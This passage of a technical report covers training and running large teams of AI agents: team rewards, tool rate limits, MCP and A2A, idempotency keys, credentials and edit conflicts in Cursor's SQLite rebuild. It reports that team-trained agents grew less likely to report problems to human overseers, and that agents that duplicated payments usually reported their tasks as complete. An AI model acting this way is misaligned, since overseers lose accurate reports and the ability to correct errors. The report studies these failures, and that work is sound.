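| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software repair) | 27.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 |

On proofs, the largest team scored 39.0% and a single agent scored 23.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from the extra tokens, because a single agent that wrote as many tokens scored 38.8%. The smaller teams did better than the largest, which suggests that six or eight specialists were too many for one proof. JobBench shows the clearest gain from working together, since the largest team beat both alternatives by at least four points. On the web searches, separate attempts did best, presumably because only one agent had to find the answer and the selector could recognise it.

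The largest team did worse than one agent on both coding benchmarks in the table, but the evidence from SWE-Bench Pro is weak. Its scores are all consistent with a set of 51 problems, which would mean that one agent solved 14, the largest team solved 12 and the team with two hires solved 18. On ProgramBench, the largest team and the single agent scored almost the same.

The largest team's main advantage was that it finished in about a third of the time a single agent took with as many tokens. A proof, for example, took the team 48 minutes and the single agent 132. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from token counts and tool times, much as Anthropic did. However, the rules did not let the single agent submit early. Some of its last hour may have added nothing, so it might have reached the same score sooner if it could have stopped.

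Working in parallel also doesn't save time on every job. When the researchers limited the time for the research phase of the DRACO tasks, the team fell behind a single agent only at the shortest limit, three minutes. On EdgeBench, a set of engineering and research problems that run for up to 12 hours, teams with two or four hires overtook the single agent after about 25 minutes. They finished only slightly ahead, at 19.2% and 19.8% against 18.5%, and the team with eight hires finished just behind the single agent.

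These comparisons probably favour the teams a little, because only a fifth of the training attempts used a single agent and the model had less practice at working alone. Zarov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train a second model entirely on solo work, so they can't tell how much of the final performance came from training as a team.

### Teams without a manager

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, made that comparison with much smaller models. Their teams consist of identical agents without a leader or assigned roles. Each agent has its own history and its own copy of the task, and the others know only what it tells them. An agent is notified when a message arrives and decides when to read it. After an agent has written at most 1,024 tokens, the harness checks for notices and gives other agents a turn on the machine, so a long train of thought can't hold up the rest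 of the team.

The whole team receives one reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with 40% of its tokens earns 0.9, one that succeeds with 80% earns 0.8, and one that fails earns 0 regardless of how many tokens it used. If longer failures were penalized more, a struggling team would learn to give up early. The reward depends on the best result because rewarding the average would encourage every agent to solve the problem for itself.

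The software compares eight teams that attempt the same problem and calculates each team's advantage from R with the formula given earlier. Every token a member writes receives the team's advantage, so the method assigns credit almost as Avalon-M1 does. However, the teams learn to save different things. A deadline or a limit on critical steps rewards teams for finishing sooner, even if they use many more tokens. The s³ reward penalizes every token, including those in redundant messages, so it suits an operator who cares more about cost than time.

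In the first test, each of four agents held a secret number, and the team had to return all four in order. Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%, because agents gained nothing by sending their numbers to the others. Teams trained to imitate successful ones reached 35%.

The same model, trained in teams of four agents, still succeeded more than 20 times as often as the imitators in teams of eight, but every method struggled in teams of sixteen. Small errors add up in such a task as the team grows. If each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent receives all the other agents' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four and 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

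The second test was a search that any agent could complete alone. The agents looked for the exit in a maze of 391 rooms, where exploring everything could take up to 780 moves, usually more than one agent's token allowance permitted. Jha and colleagues compared the teams with best-of-N using agents trained alone, with the same number of practice runs and token allowance per agent. With six agents, the team succeeded about seven percentage points more often. With four, the difference was too small to be reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. With many agents, both methods nearly always found the exit, so the benefit of training as a team was needing fewer agents. Four trained teammates did nearly as well as six agents trained alone.

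This is better evidence than Avalon-M1 provides that training agents together has a benefit beyond that of using more agents and tokens. It doesn't show which part of the training mattered. Rewarding each agent separately worked just as well in the maze, where a teammate's report helps an agent earn its own reward. Before reinforcement learning, the agents were also trained on examples of valid exploration, which included messages for the teams. Without those examples, four teammates had no significant advantage over the best of four solo agents. The study covers two artificial tasks and one training run per condition, so a repeat could change some of the results.

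### How trained teams organised themselves

Early in training on the number task, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, in about 80% of teams, every agent announced its number to everyone exactly once, and hardly any agent checked its messages before doing so. But among agents with individual rewards, more and more waited to read the others' numbers first, and many eventually sent nothing.

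Agents in the maze learnt to claim different branches and to report which ones they had finished. Every agent saw the doors in the same order, so teams that couldn't communicate tended to crowd into the first branch and did much worse when the exit was behind the third door. Teams that could communicate did about equally well wherever the exit was, and the rooms their members explored overlapped nearly 50% less.

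The larger Avalon-M1 teams developed a hierarchy. Zarov and colleagues found that in 15 environments where teams built software from scratch, lead engineers made up about 1% of hires for the first 80 training steps and 11% by the end. The leads made twice as many tool calls for production work as other specialists and spent only 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others, so they weren't middle managers in the usual sense. Teammates sent them work and read their records to see how the project was going.

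The teams' opening plans changed to match. The share of plans that gave each agent a different component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. Having one agent build the program may spare the team from fitting together components that different agents have built. Across the training tasks, the share of teams in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.

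The data don't show that this structure made the teams better. The same shift towards one main builder appeared on coding benchmarks where the largest team had no clear advantage over a single agent. The new structure may have improved on the old one, or the agents may have become better programmers for other reasons. The harness supplied a chief executive from the start, so the model learnt to add a layer to a hierarchy that already existed. The s³ harness would have allowed a leader to emerge, but in the number task all the agents sent about the same number of messages.

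Communication grew during training, and larger teams spent more of their time on it. In long projects, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. The best-scoring large teams spent only 15% to 20%, which suggests that many of the others were still talking too much. Lines of code rose with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote only about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended projects and 0.31 on projects with a fixed specification, which makes sense if extra agents are more useful when there are several approaches to try. However, lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and leaving the chief executive out of the count lowers the exponent.

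The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate also rose, from 10% to nearly 60%. But in two of three test scenarios, agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the reward explains the drop in reporting, since agents could raise the team's score by helping a teammate but not by reporting to an outsider.

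## Connecting many agents to software tools

Even a team of agents that has learnt to cooperate well has no effect until another program accepts its tool calls. Suppose an agent in an accounts department has to charge a customer for an invoice. The model server, a machine that runs the model for many agents at once, processes the agent's context and generates a tool call with the customer's number and the amount. The harness checks that the agent may use this tool, attaches a credential such as an access key, and sends the request over the network. A gateway at the payment service counts the request against the rate limit, and the service checks the credential and charges the customer. The agent can continue only after the reply returns through the harness to the model server.

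A thousand agents may share the same gateway and model servers, and a network fault that one agent might encounter once a year happens daily across the group.

### What each agent needs

An agent that runs programs needs its own sandbox, because agents that share one can overwrite each other's files and compete for memory. The lightest kind is a separate process on a shared operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, which separates the agents more strongly but uses more memory and takes longer to start. In a talk published by Anthropic (2026), Alexi Robbins of Cursor said his company chose virtual machines because agents on a programmer's own computer competed for its resources, couldn't check their own work and were limited to one or two tasks at a time. In a virtual machine, each agent can open a browser and test its changes. These agents now make more than 30% of the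 changes that Cursor merges into its own code.

The agent also needs a way to access the service. A programming interface exchanges structured data, so a call can be quick and use few tokens. A browser works on sites without such an interface, but the agent has to load, read and click through each page.

Finally, each agent needs a share of the model server. Jha and colleagues explain that a server can work on only a fixed number of texts at once and has limited memory for the agents' histories. It stores the results of processing each history so that it doesn't have to process the whole history again at every turn. If there is room for 10 million tokens and the average history is 100,000 tokens long, the server can hold 100 agents. An agent still takes up memory while it waits for a tool. If the server gives that memory to another agent, it has to process all 100,000 tokens again when the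 tool replies. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) calls this cache thrashing. There are few public figures on how much it slows large groups, so an operator should time the same task with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents running.

### Where an agent's time goes

Estimates of how much of their time agents spend waiting for tools vary widely. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), an agent that operated a desktop computer spent 76% to 96% of its time on planning and reflection, which are mostly calls to the model. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that the desktop sandbox took more than 70% of the time in a similar application, and that running experiments took 90% in another of its ten applications. Faster models may explain part of the difference, since the same tool takes a larger share of the total time when the model takes less.

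Coding agents fall in between. On 144 tasks in *AgentCgroup* (2026), the model took 40% to 45% of the time, the tools 13% to 24%, and starting the sandbox and the agent 31% to 48%. Start-up takes a smaller share of a longer job because it happens only once. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026), tools took 13% to 48% of the time and the harness up to 9%. By Amdahl's law, when tools take 48% of the time, even an instant model would only about double the speed.

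The slowest calls also matter more than the average suggests when a team has to wait for its slowest agent. *TraceLab* (2026) covers 253,391 tool calls by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and separates the time a tool spent running from the delay around it. The delay made up 18.6% of the total time. It was typically 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred was delayed by 10 seconds or more, possibly because it had to wait for approval. If 100 agents each make one call, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is delayed that long.

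### When agents outnumber a service's capacity

If each agent queries the same customer database every 20 seconds, a thousand agents make 50 calls a second. If the database accepts only 10 calls a second, it can support 10 × 20 = 200 agents at that rate, and the other 800 don't increase the total number of queries completed.

This is an application of Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

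average number in a system = rate at which they pass through × average time each spends in it

If 1,000 agents share a limit of 10 calls a second, each agent can make one call every 1,000/10 = 100 seconds. It works for 20 of those seconds and waits for 80. Adding another 1,000 agents would raise each agent's wait to 180 seconds without increasing the total rate of lookups.

The law also gives the number of sandboxes starting at any moment. *SpecBox* (2026) reports that starting a sandbox for a tool call can take seconds. If each of the 50 calls a second needed a new sandbox that took two seconds to start, about 100 would be starting at once. *EffGen* (2026) reports a median of 28 milliseconds for a trivial program in a separate process, which would mean only one or two. SpecBox starts the sandbox an agent will probably need while the model is still writing. This hides the delay if the guess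 is right but wastes computing power otherwise.

Waiting begins well before a service is full. Calls arrive unevenly, and a service can't save up its idle moments for the next rush. If calls arrive at random and take varying times to handle, a standard formula for a single queue is

average wait = s × u/(1 − u)

Here s is the average time to handle one call and u is the share of capacity in use. For a service that handles 10 calls a second, s is 0.1 seconds, and the average wait is 0.1 seconds at 50% of capacity, 0.9 seconds at 90% and 9.9 seconds at 99%. The formula assumes that new calls keep coming however long the queue gets, but an agent usually sends nothing while it waits. For 200 agents, a calculation that allows for this gives an average wait of about one second. Agents that all start together cause longer queues than random arrivals do.

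Many services refuse any call above the limit with an error instead of queuing it, and an agent that retries immediately may use up more of its allowance. The harness should wait longer after each refusal and add a random delay, so that agents refused at the same moment retry at different times.

An operator can get more out of the same 10 calls a second in several ways:

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Cost |
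|---|---|---|
| One queue for all agents | The group never exceeds the limit | Agents still wait, and a call may be pointless by the time its turn comes |
| Caching (keeping answers for reuse) | If 60% of lookups repeat an earlier one, 500 agents stay busy | Agents may act on old answers |
| Batching (several lookups in one request) | With ten per request, up to 2,000 agents stay busy, if the limit counts requests | Calls wait for the batch to fill, and half a batch may fail |
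| Staggered starts | 200 agents start over 20 seconds instead of all at once | The last agent starts late |
| A local copy of the data | Lookups no longer reach the service | Storage, and regular updates |
| Priority rules | Urgent calls go first | The least urgent may never get a turn |

Queues and priority rules divide a tool's capacity among the agents but don't increase it. Caching is often the best first step, because copies of one model working on related tasks tend to make the same requests. It works much better for information that rarely changes, such as a product manual, than for information that changes often, such as a bank balance. If the tools still can't keep up, running 200 agents costs less than running 1,000 and achieves the same.

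### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Without a common standard, programmers have to write separate code to connect each harness to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives every tool the same way to list what it can do, receive a call and return a result. Its main software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), although automated installations can inflate such figures.

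The 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed the need for sessions, which had been an obstacle to running many agents. The protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026) shows the same tool call before and after the change. Previously, an agent's software had to open a session and get a session number from the tool's server. Every later call had to include that number and go back to the machine that issued it, even if that machine was busy and others were free. Now each call contains everything a server needs, so any free machine can handle it. Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* describes the old sessions as incompatible with how cloud services grow.

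A tool that needs to keep information between calls can return a label, such as a basket number, which the model includes in its next call. Each request's header names the tool, so a gateway can limit each tool separately without reading the whole message. Tool lists now come with an expiry time, so agents can reuse them until then. For long jobs, an optional extension lets the server return a task number immediately, and the agent's software can request the result later.

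The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents that different organisations run. Each agent publishes a card that describes its abilities and gives its address. Another agent can read the card, give that agent a task and follow the task's progress. As the Agentic AI Foundation points out, A2A doesn't describe the tools used by the agent doing the task. Google launched the protocol in April 2025, and its first stable version followed in March 2026. The foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). One of them, Huawei, uses A2A to let its phone assistant pass long tasks to agents inside apps.

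An operator that runs 1,000 copies of one model in its own harness has little need for A2A, because the harness already carries their messages. The protocol is more useful when work has to pass to a supplier's agent. Even there, it has no standard directory of agents and no common vocabulary for their skills (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*), so the operator has to build its own index or pay for a model call to match each task to an agent. A request for a list of tasks returns at most 100, so checking on 10,000 takes 100 requests.

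Neither protocol increases the number of calls a database can accept per second or decides which agent should go first. Both also leave the problem of lost replies, which gets worse as the number of calls grows. In the Model Context Protocol, a broken connection loses the reply to a call in progress, and the client must send the call again as a new request with a new ID (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). This is harmless for a search, but it can cause a payment to be made twice.

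### Lost replies and repeated actions

When an agent sends a payment request and gets no reply, it can't tell whether the request or the reply was lost. If the request was lost, the customer hasn't paid and the agent should try again, but if only the reply was lost, trying again charges the customer twice. A group of agents making 50 calls a second makes 4.3 million calls a day. If one call in 100,000 loses its reply, the agents face this choice about 43 times a day.

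Checking the account before retrying is an obvious precaution. Li (2026) tested how well this works in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine models and six simulated services over 25,930 runs. The tasks included billing customers and announcing software releases, and each instruction told the agent to do everything exactly once. When a request had gone through but the reply was missing, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first, while weaker models repeated it in 18%.

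If a payment request is still in transit, an agent that checks for the payment finds nothing and tries again, and then both requests arrive. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs with such delays, and in 74% of those where the network delivered one request twice. Li proves that checking cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in transit. Until it arrives, a late request looks the same to the agent as a lost one, so an agent that would eventually retry a lost request must also retry a late one. Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. When some delays were very long, even waiting an hour per run did worse than the remedy that payment services already use.

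That remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to an action. The service records the label with the result, and if another request arrives with the same label, it returns that result instead of acting again. When every service in Li's test accepted such keys, agents used them in 98% of runs and the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried. The faults in the test were deliberate, so these rates don't show how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

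If a request is repeated with the same key while the first is still in progress, Ripple, a payments company, tells the sender to try again later. It returns an error if a request reuses a key with different contents, and it offers no protection against duplicates if a request has no key. Language models make mismatches more likely because, as Munjal notes, they tend to reword a request when they retry it. The harness should therefore create the key, save the exact request before sending it and resend the saved copy on a retry. Munjal also warns that MCP doesn't check whether a tool labeled as safe to repeat actually is.

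*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) combined keys with a check before each retry. In 300 simulated runs with one small model, this reduced duplicates without much effect on how many tasks succeeded. The software calculates each key from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and the time period. If two agents both try to pay invoice 4417, they produce different keys and the customer could pay twice. A retry in the next time period would also get a new key. If the key left out the agent and the time, two genuine orders for the same item would look like one. A key based on the task, such as "payment of invoice 4417", avoids both problems.

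The service must also store the key for long enough. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) describes a working design whose records expire after 15 minutes, which is reasonable for its purpose of reading a dataset page by page. But some of the late requests in Li's test took up to two hours, and a payment service that deleted its keys after 15 minutes would process those as new.

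Agents are unlikely to report such errors themselves. In 90% of the runs where an agent duplicated an action, it reported the task as complete.

### Limiting what a mistake can cost

A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it, so it can reveal a mistake that idempotency keys wouldn't prevent, such as an agent doing the wrong thing once. CLI Agent Spec's *Idempotency*, a community guide for command-line tools, gives its top score only to tools that offer a dry run for every command that changes something. Another agent may change the same records after the preview, so the real command should check that nothing has changed since.

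MCP now has a standard way for tools to pause for confirmation. Before deleting three files, a tool can return the question "Delete 3 files?" and act only when the client repeats the call with an answer. A person can't answer every such question from a thousand agents, so the harness has to approve routine ones by rule and forward only those above a certain cost or risk.

Acting in stages limits how many people a mistake reaches. A group of agents sending 20,000 emails can save them all as drafts, send 20, wait for complaints and failed deliveries, then send 500 and wait again before sending the rest. This only helps if each pause is long enough for problems to appear.

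Spending caps need more care with a group of agents than with one. A limit of $50 per agent allows 1,000 agents to spend $50,000. A shared limit can fail too. If $500 is left and all 1,000 agents check the balance at the same moment, each sees enough money for a $100 order, and together they spend $100,000. To prevent this, the program that holds the budget has to check the balance and deduct the amount in a single step, before the order goes out. Then five orders go through and the program refuses the other 995. The cap must also be stored outside the agents' sandboxes so that they can't change it.

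### Narrow and expiring permissions

If a thousand agents share one administrator's password, a mistake or an attack on any of them puts everything at risk, and cancelling the password to stop one agent stops all the others. An agent that reads invoices should have a credential that only allows it to read invoices. In Akuma's design, the tool's code can perform only three kinds of operation on one database table. Akuma explains why in a code comment: "Every action granted here is effectively available to any tool call the model makes."

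That design supplies only one identity for the software that calls it. The database checks that each label for stored data belongs to the identity using it, but this check can't distinguish between agents that share an identity. Each agent in a group therefore needs its own, which also lets the operator cancel one agent's access while the rest continue.

Credentials should expire because agents finish, crash or leave copies of them in files. If credentials last 15 minutes, a stolen one soon becomes useless, and a thousand agents need just over one renewal a second on average. But if the agents all start together, their renewals also fall due together, so their starts should be staggered to avoid overloading the login service, just as they should be for other services.

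Delegation can also expose credentials. When an A2A agent needs a credential during a task, it can pause and pass the request back to whoever gave it the work, sometimes through several other agents. Ghumare warns that if the credential returns by the same route, every agent in the chain can read it. The credential should go directly to the agent that needs it, and permission for one step shouldn't carry over to the next.

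### Services that block or charge agents

A customer's permission doesn't guarantee that an agent can use a website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an assistant in its Comet browser that shopped from customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon had told Perplexity that its products weren't welcome in the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning that Amazon hadn't authorised the access, even if its customers had. On 4 August an appeals court cancelled the injunction because it found Amazon unlikely to win its claim under the federal anti-hacking law.

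The case isn't over, and the ruling hasn't stopped companies from shutting agents out. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, on 20 September. Maynard's *이미 사이트에서 활동하고 있는 사일런트 에이전트* reports that JPMorgan blocked outside agents from customers' accounts on 13 October. Maynard works for Akamai, which sells software for controlling traffic from agents. Other blocks are accidental. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that Walmart, a partner of Meta, stopped Muse with a test to check that visitors are human.

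Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* describes how Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, sorts AI traffic into search, training and agents that act for a person. Since 15 September, websites new to Cloudflare have by default blocked agents on pages with advertisements. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* also describes a scheme that pays site owners when their content appears in a chatbot's answers.

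The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, gives automated visitors higher request limits if they identify themselves more strongly. Its *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* (2026) reports that the foundation blocks or slows about 25% of automated requests, which come from crawlers that break its rules. The foundation directs companies that need bulk data to a high-volume service.

An operator should agree on access and usage limits with a service before increasing the number of agents. The service may not notice one agent that looks like an ordinary customer, but it may mistake a thousand from the same network address for an attack and stop them all by blocking that address.

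## Keeping shared work consistent

A tool call can do exactly what an agent intended and still spoil another agent's work. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded a case with just two agents on a cluster, a set of machines that runs a company's online services. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on several services, and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, using the version the live service was running. A listed the services before the trial copy existed, and B read the live service's version before A repaired that service. B then built its copy, A repaired everything on its list, and both reported success. The copy was running the faulty version, and nobody was likely to notice until customers' requests reached it.

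Either agent could have gone first without trouble. If B had, A would have found the trial copy and repaired it, and if A had, B would have copied the repaired version. Database engineers' standard for parallel work is that the result should match what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order. B's mistake was to rely on information that had gone out of date. Agents can also lose work when two of them open the same file and the second to save overwrites the first one's changes. Sometimes both changes survive but are incompatible.

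### How collisions grow

Suppose a project has 1,000 files and each agent edits three of them at random. Two agents avoid each other only if all three of the second agent's files miss the first agent's three, so the chance that they collide is

p = 1 − (997/1000 × 996/999 × 995/998) ≈ 0.009

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, of which about 1.7 collide. With 200 agents, there are 19,900 pairs and about 179 collisions, so ten times as many agents produce roughly 100 times as many collisions.

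The number of changes that need reconciling grows more slowly, because agents add their changes one at a time. On average, 1.6 of the 20 agents would find that another agent had already changed one of their files, compared with 107 of the 200. The share of changes that need reconciling still rises from 8% to more than half.

Real edits aren't random, which makes collisions more likely. If each agent also has a one-in-ten chance of editing one popular file, such as a list of settings, that file alone adds an average of 199 colliding pairs among the 200 agents. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, tried to merge pairs of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) that agents had open at the same time, taking one pair from each of 747 projects. When both pull requests came from the same agent product, 19.8% of the pairs conflicted, more than twenty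 times the rate in the random example.

The figure for pairs from different products was 41.7%, but this may not mean that different products work badly together. When *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 projects, the gap narrowed to 28.3% against 43.3% and could be due to chance. In *AgenticFlict* (2026), about 28% of 107,000 agent pull requests conflicted with the main version of their project.

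These studies count only textual conflicts, so they miss changes that merge cleanly but then fail to compile, or that compile but do the wrong thing. In about 42% of the conflicts that Xu and colleagues found, one agent had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had created the same file with different contents.

### Locks, checks, copies and ownership

| Method | When two agents collide | Main cost as agents increase |
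|---|---|---|
| Locks | The second agent waits | Queues, and agents that block each other |
| Optimistic checking | The system refuses the second write | Repeated work |
| Separate copies | Someone merges them at the end | Conflicts, and faults that merging doesn't reveal |
| Ownership of areas | The planner tries to prevent it | Planning, and overlaps as the areas shrink |

**Locks** suit databases, which hold them for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while it thinks, and others have to wait. This is partly why locks failed in Cursor's browser project. Agents also read far more than they change. In the cluster case, both agents locked the list of services while they read it, and each then needed to change something the other had locked. Neither could continue until the software cancelled B and threw away its work. The job took 53.1 seconds with locks and 50.2 seconds when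 the agents took turns. Over ten cases that Lyu and colleagues designed to cause collisions, locking was only 4% faster than taking turns.

**Optimistic checking**, which Cursor tried next, lets agents work without waiting. The system compares version numbers and rejects an agent's change if anything the agent relied on is out of date. Suppose an agent's task takes ten minutes, and other agents change something it has read once every 20 minutes on average. The chance that nothing changes during the task is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so the agent needs about 1.6 attempts on average. With ten times as many agents, the chance falls to e^(−5), or 0.7%, and the average rises to about 150 attempts. In the ten collision cases, optimistic checking was 7% slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens.

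Refusing an agent's edit is much less disruptive if the agent can keep most of its work. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives a refused agent the current text, the changes since it last read the file and a short reservation. The reservation stops two agents from endlessly invalidating each other's edits.

**Separate copies** avoid both waiting and refusals, but agents discover conflicts only after they finish. Liu and colleagues tested four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16 software libraries with missing code. On average, the agents passed 63.8% of a library's tests with separate copies and 82.5% with a shared copy and version checks. A single agent passed 66.4%. On the libraries whose parts depended most on each other, the agents scored 36.3% with separate copies and 70.9% with a shared copy and checks. With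 the other two models, the team with checks passed more tests in total, but a single agent had a slightly higher average per library.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when two people give their agents separate requests that affect the same code. Some pairs of requests needed different changes to the same lines. One Claude Opus 4.8 agent that saw both requests satisfied both in 62% of these cases, while two agents that didn't know about each other did so in 16%. In other pairs, the code written for one request had to work with the code written for the other, and the success rate fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. More than half of the failures of this second kind merged without a conflict. For example, one agent's function might return a list when the other agent's code expected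 a dictionary.

Using a model that specialised in resolving merge conflicts raised the score only from 14%, which ordinary merging achieved, to 16%. Letting the agents take turns raised it to 54% for about the same number of tokens, but the hundredth agent would have to wait for 99 others. The researchers selected requests that would interfere with each other, so the results measure how well agents handle conflicts, not how often conflicts arise.

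**Ownership** gives each agent its own files or area. In scripted tests from *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026), n agents that rewrote one file at the same time caused n − 1 conflicts. Warning them didn't help, because the warnings arrived after the edits. A planner that scheduled the work beforehand prevented every conflict with up to 32 agents, though agents that all need one file presumably have to take turns.

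Lasting boundaries are hard to draw. In Liu and colleagues' four-agent runs, 91% of tasks covered a single file, but half showed signs of depending on other tasks. About 22% of first-round tasks overlapped another agent's files, rising to 35% with eight agents. Ownership also restricts only what agents write. In the cluster case, A and B never changed the same item, but B's copy was still wrong because of what B had read.

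### Cursor rebuilds SQLite

In July 2026 Cursor published its most detailed account of these problems, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Cursor had its agents write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. The agents had the 835-page manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Cursor graded the result with sqllogictest, a suite of millions of database queries with known answers. It didn't tell the agents that the suite existed, and staff checked the code afterwards for cheating.

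Cursor ran its old and new systems with the same models and time budget. Both used planners and workers. After four hours, the new system scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All the new runs later reached 100%. The difference in how the agents worked was clearest with the model Grok 4.5:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
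| Commits (saved sets of changes) in two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages (major components) | 54 | 9 |

The old run had about one conflict per commit. If the new run kept its pace for four hours, it had at most one for every two commits. Most of the drop in conflicts therefore came from the new run making about a seventieth as many changes. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the most contested file. If each had changed it once, the n − 1 rule would give 1,172 conflicts. The file had 7,771, so the agents must have kept returning to it or retrying their edits.

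The old system also wrote much longer programs. With Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, as worker, both systems eventually passed the whole suite, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as planner, the old system reached 97% with 19,013 lines, and the new one reached 100% with 4,645.

### What Cursor changed

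Several of the old system's problems began with its planners. Some unknowingly duplicated each other's designs, which would explain why the old Grok run had three separate SQL packages. Cursor now tells planners to make design decisions themselves and to check, before handing out work, that no two branches will require the same decision.

Other planners knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Merging software can't help when two planners disagree about what the program should do. Agents now write their decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference that the compiler checks. If two decisions contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

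Workers handled merge conflicts badly, either overwriting the other agent's change or giving up their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Cursor had dropped a similar role from its browser project because it delayed the work, and in tests by Mediratta and colleagues, a model that merged finished code recovered very little. The neutral agent may do better because the planners have already settled more of the underlying disagreements.

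Some files grew so large that agents' edits to them constantly collided. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up. If edits are spread evenly over a file, splitting it into ten equal parts removes nine tenths of the pairs of edits that collide.

Agents were also reluctant to change core code, a habit that Lin thinks models learnt from working on people's existing projects. Cursor now allows an agent to make a small change outside its own area, even if this breaks other code, provided it leaves a comment explaining why. Any code that relied on the old design then fails to compile, and each agent that meets an error can read the comment and update its own part.

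The last addition, the Field Guide, is a folder of notes that the agents keep for their successors. Every new agent gets the folder's index in its context. Cursor limits the index's length but lets the agents choose the contents. The most useful entries record surprises, because the model doesn't learn from one run to the next. Lin calls the results promising but gives no measurements.

Cursor also replaced Git, the standard program for storing versions of code, with its own program, which has handled around 1,000 commits a second. The browser project peaked at about 1,000 an hour. The new Grok run needed very little of this capacity, since it made about one commit every seven seconds.

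### What the SQLite runs cost

The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* lists the costs from Cursor's chart:

| Models | Cost |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 for both | $1,928 |
| Fable 5 planning, Composer 2.5 working | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 alone | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 for both | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 alone | $20,057 |

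Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, so their price had the largest effect on total cost. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the cheapest run, where Opus produced a small share of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost. The planner's price doesn't reliably predict the total. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it planned so briefly that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, which made the whole run more expensive. Cursor graded the runs that used Opus or Fable alone only informally, so those runs have no comparable scores to weigh against their costs.

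Cursor was testing its own product, on a task its old system was known to struggle with. It changed many things at once, so the results don't show which remedies mattered. The task also suits agents unusually well. SQLite has a long, precise manual, its source code is public and may have been in the models' training data, and few programs have such a thorough test suite. In January, Willison called such suites "the cheat code" for having AI build a browser. Hiding the suite from the agents made the test fairer, but Cursor could still use it to see whether a run was going well. The suite checks whether answers are correct, so a perfect score is weak evidence about speed or recovery from a crash.

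The new system may also need adjusting for each model. Cursor wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but the agents went into runaway spirals and the company had no time to rewrite the instructions.

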